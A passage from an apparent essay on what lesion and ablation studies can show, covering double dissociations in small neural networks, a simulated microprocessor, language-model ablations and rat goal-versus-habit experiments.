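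Artificial networks can be checked more directly by changing the input. The copy with α = 0.95 draws a spiral when λ is 2.05, but a loop if the experimenter raises λ to 2.16, because 2.16 × 0.95 is about 2.05. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the lesion has not destroyed the capability to draw loops. The equivalent check for a language model would be to try stronger instructions, more examples or a different prompt before concluding that an ablation has removed an ability.

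### When the experimenter chooses the lesion

Shallice's condition about how the neurons were picked matters more for artificial networks than for patients, because ablations, unlike strokes, are often designed to produce a dissociation. Suppose a researcher wants to find the part of a language model responsible for flattery. They might average the model's activity over prompts where it flatters, do the same for prompts where it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other. They then ablate the resulting direction and find that flattery disappears while arithmetic survives. They picked the direction by contrasting the behaviours they hoped to separate, which is close to what Shallice wanted to exclude. In Wood's network, the same subtraction would have identified the two crucial units.

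In a large network, it is easy to find a direction that distinguishes two sets of prompts. With 100 prompts and 1,000 units, some direction will almost always perfectly separate any 50 of the prompts from the other 50, even if the researcher divided them by tossing a coin. An ablation that changes behaviour is better evidence than separation alone, because it shows that the direction has an effect. But if a researcher searches for one lesion that impairs task I and spares task II, and then for another that does the reverse, finding both may result more from the search than from how the network is organised.

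A tailored ablation can still be useful to a developer who only wants the flattery to stop, and who may not care how the direction was found or whether anything else about the network is modular. But a researcher making claims about the network's structure should choose the lesion using one set of prompts and test it on others, preferably with a different measure of the behaviour. It would also help to run the same search on a distinction that nobody thinks the network has separate parts for, such as prompts with an odd or even number of letters. If that search produces equally clean double dissociations, the original one is weak evidence for separate parts.

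### A network that inflects words

Random lesions avoid the problem of tailoring, but they can produce opposite deficits too. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained networks to form English plurals and past tenses. Each network had 130 input units, 200 hidden units (which lie between input and output) and 160 output units. The input gave the sounds of a one-syllable word and a marker for plural or past tense, and the output gave those of the inflected word. The same connections handled all the words, both regular ones such as "houses" and irregular ones such as "mice". Training began with 20 common words and gradually added rarer ones.

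Juola and Plunkett lesioned the network as soon as it had seen every word. They expected it to be most sensitive to damage then, because its performance on the full vocabulary was at its worst. The undamaged network was already much better at some classes of word than others.

| Word class | Words in the training set | Correct before damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular nouns | 2,254 | 99% |
| Regular verbs | 824 | 97% |
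| Irregular verbs | 122 | 90% |
| Irregular nouns | 26 | 77% |

Juola and Plunkett then made 1,065 separate lesions to this one network, each of which removed a random 3% of the connections. That is about 1,740 of 58,000 connections, if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. To allow for the different starting scores, they expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged score for that class. A few lesions raised a score above 100%, presumably by removing connections that had been causing errors.

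The scores formed skewed bell curves. Most lesions did moderate harm, while some did very little and others a great deal. Scores on different classes were loosely correlated. Juola and Plunkett plotted irregular nouns against regular verbs and found some lesions that spared the nouns and damaged the verbs, and others that did the opposite. All had removed the same proportion of the same network's connections. Lesions with opposite effects were easy to find for every combination of classes except regular and irregular verbs, where few lesions left irregular verbs much less impaired than regular ones.

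Part of the scatter must come from the small number of irregular nouns. The undamaged network got 20 of them right, so each noun lost to a lesion lowers the score by 5 percentage points. If each noun had an independent 70% chance of surviving, chance alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 10 points. For the regular nouns, the same calculation gives about 1 point. Plunkett and Bandelow extended the work in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* and concluded that double dissociations due to chance should be extremely rare, though more likely when the test has few items. They contrast their network with models such as Plaut's reading network, in which different regions specialise during training, so that lesions in chosen places have predictable effects.

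### How selecting extreme cases creates a double dissociation

Rare cases can still dominate a literature if they are the ones researchers publish. Juola and Plunkett imagine a neurologist in an emergency ward, where most patients with head injuries have an uninteresting mixture of symptoms. The few whose cases are published show deficits that are possible but may not be typical.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that after damage, the scores on two word classes have the same average and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6. The gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of

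10 · √(2 · (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 8.9 points

Half of all lesions leave a gap of less than about 6 points between the two classes, which is too small to be of interest. But about 1.3% leave the first class at least 20 points ahead, and another 1.3% leave the second class ahead by as much. Among 1,065 lesions we would expect 13 or 14 of each kind, enough to make about 180 opposite pairs. Two lesions drawn at random would form such a pair only about once in 3,000 tries.

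Most of these pairs would be cross-overs. They would correctly rule out a single shared resource, because the lesions differ in which connections they removed as well as in how much harm they did. But the network has 58,000 connections, and learning that damage to it can vary in more than one way tells us very little about how it handles plurals and past tenses.

Brown's parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes a similar selection. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and keeps only the few with a specific display fault. She finds that their damage overlaps at the video card and concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, because computers do have video cards. But choosing cases by their symptoms would produce a tidy set of cases whether or not such a component existed.

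Researchers who report every lesion, as Juola and Plunkett did, can compare the most extreme pair with what random lesions of the same size produce. They can also divide the test words in half, choose the most extreme lesions using one half, and measure how much of the gap between word classes remains in the other. Repeating the test with the same words would not help, because a lesioned network of this kind gives the same answers every time. If a large gap persists with new words, the lesion has probably hit connections that matter more for one class than for the other.

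### Whether larger networks behave the same way

The main reply to these simulations is that the networks are too small. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. It had to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three when the first four were all 0s or all 1s. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 0.9% of the ordinary strings and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50% of the ordinary strings and 25% of the exceptions. These units had a large influence on the output but no identifiable function, so the network did not meet Shallice's condition about influence, even though it had twice as many hidden units as it needed. Weakening all the weights together, a form of damage whose effects depend less on individual units, impaired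 performance only on the exceptions.

Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* explains why larger networks should show mainly single dissociations. Regular words reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them sooner. By the end of training, its output for these words is usually well past the threshold for a correct answer, so it takes more damage to cause an error. Common words have the same advantage over rare ones. Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations become single ones as networks grow, except for resource artefacts such as a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular words.

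This is compatible with Juola and Plunkett's results, because Bullinaria is describing the average effect of damage, which favours regular words, while Juola and Plunkett are describing the scatter around that average. If many small contributions add up independently, the scatter shrinks as the network grows. With a hundred times as many connections, the standard deviation of 8.9 points in the invented example would fall to about 0.9, and a chance gap of 20 points would almost never occur. Random lesions to a modern language model are therefore unlikely to produce striking double dissociations by chance. But most ablation studies choose their targets, and carefully chosen lesions can still produce such dissociations however large the network is. A larger network also gives the researcher more candidate lesions to search.

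Random damage can also fail to reveal modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. If a lesion removes 10 units at random, the chance that it spares the division module is about 5%. If it removes 40, the chance is about 1 in 200,000. A researcher could make thousands of these larger lesions without seeing a clean dissociation, and wrongly conclude that the network had no modules.

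Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, damaged their networks and also looked inside them. They trained 20 networks on the task of copying and flipping digits, then removed one hidden unit at a time. On average, about five of the 16 lesions in each network favoured the ordinary strings and about four favoured the exceptions. In one network they analysed in detail, the units whose loss hurt performance on the exceptions responded specifically to exceptional strings. They conclude that a double dissociation in a model requires some specialisation. This is hard to reconcile with the loops and spirals, but it seems right for lesions to single units.

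Even then, the deficits were a misleading guide to what the units did. In another network, which judged logical arguments, one unit responded to both "If … then" and "Not both … and" problems, but removing it caused errors only on the "If … then" problems. The network could evidently solve the others without it. Someone who saw only the errors would conclude that the unit handled only "If … then" problems.

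### Transistors that only one game needs

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) made a similar point with a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

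Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For another 200, disabling any one stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.) A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would together make a perfect double dissociation. The simulation behaves identically every time, so the result does not depend on chance, and Jonas and Kording tested every transistor rather than a selection.

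Yet no transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong. The processor came out in 1975, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, and the game appeared in 1981. The instructions for each game are in memory, and the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits. Suppose one transistor is needed only for subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only game of the three that subtracts before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would stop only that game, but a fourth game might need it too. Unlike the network that draws loops and spirals, the processor has separate components, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The lesions don't reveal them because each game uses many different operations.

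Jonas and Kording suggest controlling which code the processor runs during a lesion test. If it only repeated one arithmetic operation, the lesions would show which transistors that operation needs. Testing many more games would also help, since a transistor specific to Donkey Kong should not matter to any other game. Researchers studying an AI agent could likewise vary the target while keeping the route and obstacles the same, then vary the route and obstacles while keeping the target the same. A part that matters in only one of two complicated tests may perform an ordinary operation that the other test didn't require.

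The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the processor and the brain "provocative, but misleading". He told Science News that a processor's software is distinct from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware", and that brains have many backup circuits. Trained networks resemble brains in lacking a separation between software and hardware, because the weights that do the computing also store what the network has learned. A network could therefore contain a part that training shaped for one task, which the 6502 could not. The processor shows only that a part being necessary for just one of three tasks is weak evidence that it was shaped for that task.

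## A reading network with opposite deficits for concrete and abstract words

Training can shape part of a network for one kind of task more than another without reserving that part for the task. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, describe such a network, which pronounces printed words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place leaves it worse at concrete words than abstract ones, and damage in another place does the reverse, much like the problems of two patients.

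### PW and CAV

The patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. CAV could not read "milk" or "tree" but could read "applause", "evidence" and "inferior". Each patient outscored the other on one type of word, so different amounts of one shared resource cannot explain the scores.

PW had deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people replace a printed word with one of similar meaning, such as "ocean" for "river". They usually also confuse words that look alike, and nearly all of them find abstract words harder than concrete ones. KF, the patient who could reliably repeat only one spoken item, also had more trouble with abstract words, reading 14% of them compared with 73% of concrete words. CAV was the only patient Plaut and Shallice knew of who found concrete words harder.

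Plaut and Shallice explain the opposite deficits by proposing that concrete and abstract words use the same system but rely on its parts to different degrees. The traditional inference would be that the mind has a separate module for each kind of word.

### From letters to meaning to sound

Plaut and Shallice trained their network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words. They chose the words in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role", so that neither kind had an advantage in spelling.

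Activity starts in 32 units that represent the letters. It passes through ten intermediate units to 98 semantic units, each standing for one feature of meaning, such as "sweet", "has legs" or "involves change". Another ten intermediate units connect the semantic units to 61 units that represent speech sounds.

The semantic units also exchange activity with ten clean-up units, which pull a slightly wrong meaning towards a stored one. Suppose the letters of "tart" fully activate "sweet" but activate "for eating" at only half strength. The clean-up units receive this pattern and send back activity that strengthens "for eating" and weakens any feature that doesn't belong. After several cycles the pattern settles on the meaning of "tart". A stored pattern that nearby patterns settle into is called an attractor. Plaut and Shallice added random noise to the letters during training, which encouraged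 the network to develop strong attractors. The speech-sound units have their own ten clean-up units.

Concrete and abstract words differ in their meanings, which Plaut and Shallice wrote by hand, and no unit is reserved for either kind. A concrete word has 18.2 features on average and an abstract word 4.7. This choice had some independent support from an earlier study by Jones, which found that people can more easily think of things to say about words that call up an image, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two ratings. Still, the numbers of features are an assumption, and all the lesion results for concrete and abstract words depend on it.

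### Damage on the input side and in the clean-up loop

The intact network pronounced all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice removed random connections from one set at a time, making 50 lesions for each combination of location and severity. The table gives the average scores after some of these lesions.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
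| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate to semantic units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Semantic to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Semantic to clean-up units | 50% | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| Semantic to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up to semantic units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

The first lesion in the table and the 70% lesion between semantic and clean-up units form a cross-over. Damage on the input side hurt abstract words more at every severity, while damage to the clean-up loop hurt concrete words more only when it was severe. The need for severe damage would fit the rarity of patients like CAV. But the network's average gaps between concrete and abstract words are smaller than the patients'. The largest was about 28 points, compared with 54 for PW.

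Plaut and Shallice attribute the pattern to the number of features in each word's meaning. An abstract word has only four or five, too few to affect the clean-up units much, so it depends mostly on the direct route from letters to meaning. If damage to this route makes the initial meaning inaccurate, the clean-up loop can often repair a concrete word but not an abstract one. Severe damage to the loop removes the support that concrete words depend on, while the direct route alone is still enough for many abstract words.

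The activity of the intact network partly supports this explanation. Concrete words drove most clean-up units close to 0 or 1, whereas abstract words left many of them near 0.5, where they do little to distinguish words. But Plaut and Shallice also found that, before the clean-up loop had acted, abstract words were farther from their final meanings than concrete words were. One might expect the reverse if abstract words depend more on the direct route. The clean-up loop does seem to matter more for concrete words, but the roles of the two routes are less distinct than the explanation suggests.

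The network's mistakes also resembled the patients'. After damage to the direct route, 15.6% of its errors replaced an abstract word with its concrete partner, as in "tart" for "tact", and 3.9% replaced a concrete word with its abstract partner. After damage to the clean-up loop, the figures were 0% and 23.8%. Similarly, when CAV confused a word with one that looked like it, his answer was more abstract than the printed word 63% of the time. This supports the model better than the two opposite deficits alone, because the same difference in features accounts for both the scores and the errors.

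*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined the same double dissociation in detail, including how much the effects varied between individual lesions of equal size. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that Plaut found input-side damage mainly hurt abstract words and clean-up damage mainly hurt concrete words, but random damage in either place could produce either deficit.

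With only 20 words of each type, we should expect some exceptions of this kind. Suppose each word survives or fails independently, with the average chances in the table. About 13% of the 70% lesions between semantic and clean-up units would then spare more concrete words than abstract ones, and about 2% of the 20% lesions on the input side would spare more abstract words than concrete ones. These figures are rough, because words in a real network don't fail independently.

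Plaut concluded that such variation is a problem for studies of single patients. Someone who saw only one damaged copy of his network, with a mild advantage for concrete words, could not be sure which connections it had lost. Averaging over many lesions would show that damage to the two places has different effects, but neuropsychologists can't observe similar injuries in 50 identical brains.

### A network with only two sets of connections

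Malharin and colleagues wanted to know whether the result depended on the many layers in Plaut and Shallice's network. Their own network had 51 letter units and 113 semantic units, with no intermediate or clean-up units. One set of connections ran from the letter units to the semantic units. A second set, the recurrent connections, linked every semantic unit to every other, so activity could circulate among them.

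Malharin and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. The networks learned the concrete words faster, so they stopped training once performance on the abstract words had caught up. They then made ten copies of each network, which gave them 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set or the other.

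Damage to the letter connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 patients were worse at concrete words. Damage to this one set of connections could therefore produce either deficit. Damage to the recurrent connections almost always hurt concrete words more, with only a few borderline exceptions when the damage was mild. It made little difference which of the ten original networks a patient came from.

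The double dissociation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Malharin and colleagues counted a patient as having a deficit for whichever kind of word the patient scored worse on, however small the difference. If the average scores for concrete and abstract words are close, random variation will nearly always make some of 100 patients score worse on concrete words and others worse on abstract words, as it produced opposite deficits when the network that inflects words was lesioned.

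Their way of scoring also treats the two kinds of word differently. They measured the distance between the correct meaning *t* and the network's output *o*:

d = √(Σᵢ (oᵢ − tᵢ)²)

If damage leaves every semantic unit at zero, each missing feature adds 1 to the sum, so the distance is the square root of the number of features. With Plaut and Shallice's averages, the distance is about 4.3 for a concrete word and 2.2 for an abstract word, although the network has lost both meanings completely. If damage to the recurrent connections mostly switches features off, part of the deficit for concrete words may come from the measure. The abstract deficits after damage to the letter connections are harder to explain this way, because the bias would make abstract deficits look smaller. Counting correct and incorrect words, as Plaut and Shallice did, would help show how much of the concrete deficit comes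 from the measure.

Malharin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the recurrent connections come to specialise in keeping concrete meanings apart because those meanings share many features. This conflicts with a theory of patients' deficits in which features that often occur together should survive damage better. If they are right, some division of labour appeared even in a network they had chosen because it had little room for one.

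### Why the number of units matters

Bullinaria and Chater have a different objection to simulations like these. In a small network, one unit or connection may have so much influence that losing it looks like losing a module. Removing single connections from their network with 16 hidden units produced a nearly perfect double dissociation. Removing one connection from the input caused errors on 41.5% of ordinary strings and none of the exceptions, while removing another caused errors on 0.4% of ordinary strings and 50% of exceptions.

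Bullinaria proposes a way to check for this problem. An output unit *i* receives a contribution from each hidden unit *j*, equal to the weight of the connection times the hidden unit's activity:

cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · aⱼ

The contribution ratio divides this by the total of all the contributions to the same output unit:

C = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ

Suppose an output unit receives contributions of 6, −5 and 1, which add up to 2. Their ratios to that total are 3, −2.5 and 0.5. Removing the first would change the total from 2 to −4 and probably reverse the output. If the same total came from 100 equal contributions of 0.02, every ratio would be 0.01 and removing any one contribution would have little effect. Bullinaria calls a network fully distributed when individual contributions are small compared with their totals.

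He compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, trained on the same mixture of regular and irregular patterns, by sampling about 10,000 contribution ratios from each. Many contributions in the 30-unit network were much larger than the total they belonged to, while very few in the 100-unit network were larger than the total. Training spread the work more widely when more units were available, even though it wasn't designed to. But this took a surprisingly large number of units, tens or even hundreds of times the minimum needed to learn the task.

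When all the contributions are small, losing a random 30% of them leaves about 70% of the total, as if every weight had been multiplied by 0.7. Bullinaria counts an output as correct if its total is above 2.2 when the unit should be on, or below −2.2 when it should be off. Suppose the total is 8 for a regular word and 4 for an irregular one. The irregular word always fails first, because it fails once damage reduces the weights to 55% of their original size, while the regular word fails only when they reach 27.5%.

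This explains why most apparent double dissociations become single ones as hidden units are added. It also gives some support to the traditional inference, because if large, fully distributed networks lose only their irregular words, a patient with the opposite deficit is evidence for some other kind of organisation. Bullinaria reports that single-route models of reading can reproduce problems like those of KT, who misread irregular words, but not those of WB, who read real words well and could not read non-words.

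Spare capacity also determines how retraining affects a lesioned network. Bullinaria and Chater found that in networks close to the minimum size, retraining could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. In networks with spare units, it repaired the damage completely and left no dissociation. An ablation study that retrains the network before testing it may therefore measure the network's ability to recover more than the function of the missing part.

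### Frequent exceptions and rare rules

Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense, a network with 45 input, 45 hidden and 60 output units, seemed to contradict this account because damage hurt its regular verbs more than its irregular ones. Bullinaria points out that the irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often in training. Frequency protects items from damage as regularity does, so the irregular verbs could have held up better because they were more frequent. The network also had few units to spare and was trained further after the damage, and both of these can change the direction of a dissociation.

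In *Connectionist Dissociations, Confounding Factors and Modularity*, Bullinaria tested this explanation by varying how often the irregular items appeared. His networks had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, and they learned 200 regular and 20 irregular items. Damage mainly removed the irregular items when they were rare and the regular items when the irregular ones were common enough, so he could get a dissociation in either direction by changing the frequency.

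At a ratio of about 30 to 1 in favour of the irregular items, Bullinaria found that a little damage mostly removed regular items, while a lot of damage mostly removed irregular ones. With one kind of damage, this is an ordinary resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections lowered the two scores at different rates. By comparing these two kinds of damage, he obtained a true cross-over in a network that met his own standard for being fully distributed.

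This qualifies Bullinaria's earlier conclusion with Chater. Larger networks get rid of double dissociations that come from a few influential units, but not this one. It requires two kinds of damage and a rather careful balance between regularity and frequency. Bullinaria thinks real languages may provide that balance, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or fall out of use, leaving mostly common ones.

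Differences in training can produce opposite deficits even more directly. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained three versions of a network to form past tenses. The normal version learned every verb. The second, which lost 80% of its connections before training, learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. The third had all its connections, but the regular ending was missing from its training examples 60% of the time, as if a child had failed to hear it. It learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions.

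The third network had no lesion. It did poorly on regular verbs because of its training input, so there was no missing part to find. McClelland and Lupyan intended the example as a warning about developmental disorders, and they admit that real hearing problems would also affect exceptions.

An ablation study of an AI agent could also mistake a difference in training for a difference in structure. Suppose that in training the agent often met situations that test its skill but rarely met ones that reveal its goal, such as those in which its usual target moves. An ablation that mainly harmed whatever the agent had practised least would then look like damage to a part of the network that represents the goal. A researcher could check for this by testing whether the ablation also harms skills that were equally rare in training.

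### How much of the dispute is about the word "module"

Bullinaria and Plaut largely agree about what happens in the reading network. Bullinaria accepts that the input connections and the clean-up loop contribute to different degrees to concrete and abstract words, and that damaging one produces the opposite deficit from damaging the other. He says they disagree only about whether to call these two parts modules.

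The word "module" has several incompatible meanings. Fodor's modules are innate and hard-wired, and information from the rest of the mind can't get into them. Coltheart's definition requires none of this. Bullinaria suggests that everyone avoid the word and describe what their models do instead.

But changing the vocabulary doesn't remove every disagreement. The clean-up loop is a module in a broad sense, because it does a recognisable job and an experimenter can damage it while leaving the direct route alone, but that doesn't make it a module for concrete words. After losing 70% of the connections from semantic to clean-up units, the network failed on about 72% of concrete words and about 57% of abstract words. Most of the harm was common to both kinds of word, and the apparently selective deficit was the remaining 14 points.

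*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the older view that the mind is a set of discrete components, each with a specific function or type of representation. The reading network also has components, but none is specific to concrete or abstract words. One part produces a first version of a word's meaning and another refines it. The deficits appear only because the two kinds of word need different amounts of refinement. A researcher could presumably weaken or remove the dissociation by changing the number of features in the words' meanings, without changing the network's layout.

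The structure that designers build also differs from the specialisation that training adds. Plaut and Shallice gave their network a clean-up loop, but training made the loop more important for concrete words. The specialised hidden units that Medler and colleagues found differed only in their random weights before training. They measured specialisation by how much each unit's activity varied across inputs. A unit that is strongly active for a few inputs and silent for the rest has a high score.

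In the network that learned to copy and flip digits, this measure accounted for 78% of the variation in how many errors the loss of each unit caused. In the networks that judged logical arguments, it accounted for 81% when the units responded only to a narrow range of total input, but only 13% when they had the more usual S-shaped response, and that 13% could easily have been due to chance. Each logic network had only nine units, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the damage a lesion does is not always a good measure of how specialised the missing unit was.

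The difference between a specialised part and a dedicated one matters for separating goals from capabilities. If two parts of an agent each contributed substantially to both its goal and its skill, altering one to correct the goal would probably damage the skill too, just as cutting the clean-up loop also impaired the reading of abstract words. Ablation shows that the parts are separable only if the unintended effect is small in absolute terms, not just smaller than the intended one.

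### Whether large modern networks are distributed

A language model's individual parts could have large effects even though it has vastly more units than any of these simulations. Bullinaria's condition concerns spare capacity, and a language model also has vastly more to learn. A model with billions of weights might use a great many of them for common grammar and only a few for some unusual task, so it could be fully distributed for the grammar but not for the task.

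Some recent findings suggest that this happens. For the task that He and colleagues studied, as few as two or three attention heads were enough to produce the answer, though other sets of heads might also have been enough. A system whose answer depends on hundreds of tiny contributions would be very different. At a larger scale, Han and colleagues found that language and three kinds of reasoning use largely distinct neurons, so large models don't seem to be fully distributed in Chater and Ganis's sense either.

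Patrawala and colleagues found that layers partly reverse one another, so large contribution ratios between layers can exaggerate how much an ablation will do. Suppose one layer adds 10 to some quantity and the next subtracts 6, leaving 4. The contribution ratios are 2.5 and −1.5, which would be a bad sign in Bullinaria's networks. But his calculation assumes that the other contributions stay the same when one disappears, which is true of hidden units that feed into the same output side by side but not of successive layers. If removing the first layer's contribution also removes the second layer's subtraction, the total falls by 4, not 10.

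In a large model, measuring the influence of individual parts is better than inferring it from the size of the network. A researcher who has found two lesions with opposite effects can restore the removed units one at a time. If restoring one or two units brings back most of the lost performance, the dissociation may be a small-scale effect of the kind Bullinaria and Chater described, even in a model with billions of weights. The researcher can then repeat the experiment with lesions that leave those units intact. If the dissociation persists, that would be better evidence that the specialisation involves more of the network.

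## Lesioned rats that keep an action but lose its link to the goal

The lesions described so far all affected abilities, such as repeating digits, drawing loops or reading words. Experiments on rats come closer to separating a goal from a skill. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food or because it has always pressed the lever in that box, and the two kinds of press look the same. Psychologists have a test that distinguishes them, and lesions in different parts of the brain shift the result in opposite directions.

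### Outcome devaluation

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the test, outcome devaluation, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes its steps. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them in its home cage or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

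If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could taste them, dislike them and gradually stop pressing, even if the pressing were purely a habit. Without pellets, the rat must use its memory that pressing brings pellets, together with its knowledge that it no longer wants them, to press less. If pressing falls, the food's current value is guiding it, and psychologists call it goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit, triggered by the box and the lever regardless of whether the rat still wants the food.

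A full rat might also press the lever less because it is less hungry overall. Experimenters can control for this by testing the rat once after a meal of the food that the lever used to deliver and once after a meal of a different food. The rat is full both times, so any difference in pressing must come from the value of the lever's food.

Rats usually pass this test after moderate training and fail it after a lot of training. The result also depends on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule that delivers food after an average of 20 presses, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule, food might become available after an average of 60 seconds, and the next press collects it. A rat that presses at random 10 times a minute then waits about 66 seconds per reward, and one that presses 20 times a minute waits about 63. Pressing faster makes almost no difference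 on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits.

### Lesions in the prefrontal cortex

In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau injected a toxin that kills nerve cells into one of two neighbouring areas on the inner surface of rats' frontal lobes, the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex. After excluding five rats whose lesions had spread too far or reached only one side of the brain, they had 10 rats with prelimbic lesions, 7 with infralimbic lesions and 10 controls that had surgery without the toxin.

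Each rat then learned to press one lever for pellets and another, in a different box, for sugar solution. It got 20 sessions and about 500 rewards on one lever, but only 5 sessions and 50 rewards on the other. Killcross and Coutureau gave the rats free access to one food for an hour, then tested them for 15 minutes on each lever without rewards. Two days later they repeated the procedure with the other food.

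| Group | Presses per minute at the end of training (short / long) | Did devaluation reduce pressing after short training? | After long training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 8.9 / 15.0 | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic lesions | 6.9 / 15.3 | No | No |
| Infralimbic lesions | 8.7 / 14.1 | Yes | Yes |

As expected, the control rats' pressing was goal-directed after short training and habitual after long training. Rats with prelimbic lesions pressed out of habit on both levers, and rats with infralimbic lesions were goal-directed on both. The small differences in pressing rate between the groups at the end of training were well within the range expected by chance.

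Killcross and Coutureau also checked that the meal had made the food less valuable to the rats. When they offered the rats both foods after the test, every group ate only 2 or 3 g of the food from the meal and about 13 g of the other food. The meal also made the rats visit the food tray less often, whichever lesion they had. So the rats with prelimbic lesions had registered that the food was worth less to them, but they kept pressing for it.

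The evidence that the lesions changed the effect of devaluation is fairly good, since chance would produce differences at least that large about 1% of the time. The evidence that this depended on the amount of training is weaker, because the corresponding figure is about 4.6%. The lever with more training also had 15 sessions on an interval schedule, while the other had only ratio schedules, so the schedule may have contributed as much to the controls' habit as the repetition did. This doesn't undermine the comparison between lesions, because all three groups had the same training.

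### Lesions in the striatum

A similar pair of results comes from the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from much of the cortex. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules to press a lever for sugar. They then made some rats ill after eating sugar and gave the rest harmless saline injections. Illness put the control rats off sugar but did not reduce their pressing, as one would expect of a habit. Rats with lesions in the outer (dorsolateral) striatum went off sugar to the same degree, but they also stopped pressing for it. In *From habits to actions*, an earlier report of such an experiment, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) wrote that the lesioned rats stopped "almost completely".

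A second experiment added rats with lesions in the inner (dorsomedial) part. They kept pressing, like the control rats, so the effect was specific to the outer part. But this experiment could not show what the inner part does, because the control rats were already pressing out of habit, so there was no goal-directed behavior for a lesion to disrupt.

*The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, from the same laboratory, supplied the other half. The rats learned to press two levers for different foods, and dorsomedial lesions made before training abolished their sensitivity to devaluation. The lesions also abolished sensitivity to contingency degradation, a test in which the experimenter keeps the food attractive but makes pressing pointless. The contingency between pressing and food is

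ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a rat gets food 5% of the time when it presses and never when it doesn't, ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter starts giving free food 5% of the time when the rat isn't pressing, ΔP falls to zero, and a goal-directed rat presses less.

### Whether these are cross-overs

The prefrontal results form a cross-over if one score measures goal-directed control after short training and another measures habit after long training. Rats with infralimbic lesions did better than rats with prelimbic lesions on the first score and worse on the second. The striatal results probably form a cross-over too, but only when combined across experiments that used different training.

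Neither pair rules out a single underlying quantity, though, because both scores come from the same measurement, read in opposite directions. A rat scores well on goal-directed control if it presses less for the devalued food, and well on habit if it doesn't. A simple equation shows the problem. Suppose the rate of pressing is

R = w · p · V + (1 − w) · H

where p is how strongly the rat expects pressing to bring food, V is the food's current value, H is the strength of the habit and w is the share of control that is goal-directed. Let p · V and H both be 10 presses a minute before devaluation, and let the meal reduce V to zero. The rate then falls to 10(1 − w). A prelimbic lesion that sets w to 0 leaves it at 10, and an infralimbic lesion that sets w to 1 reduces it to 0.

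A change in w alone can therefore explain the effects of both lesions. In the network that draws loops and spirals, more feedback likewise helped with one drawing and hurt the other. De Wit and colleagues similarly complain that when a person fails the tests used on humans, researchers cannot tell whether the cause was weak goal-directed control or a strong habit.

There is still some reason to accept the equation's assumption that rats have two routes to pressing the lever. One group of lesioned rats seemed to rely only on habit and the other only on the food's value, yet both learned to press at the normal rate. Either route therefore seems to be enough by itself.

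### What the lesions separated

The lesions separated two ways of controlling the same action, only one of which depends on the value of the outcome. This is narrower than separating a goal from a capability, because no lesion stopped the rats wanting food, gave them a different goal, or made them noticeably worse at pressing. When the value of the outcome changed, the rats with prelimbic lesions changed what they wanted but kept pressing as before.

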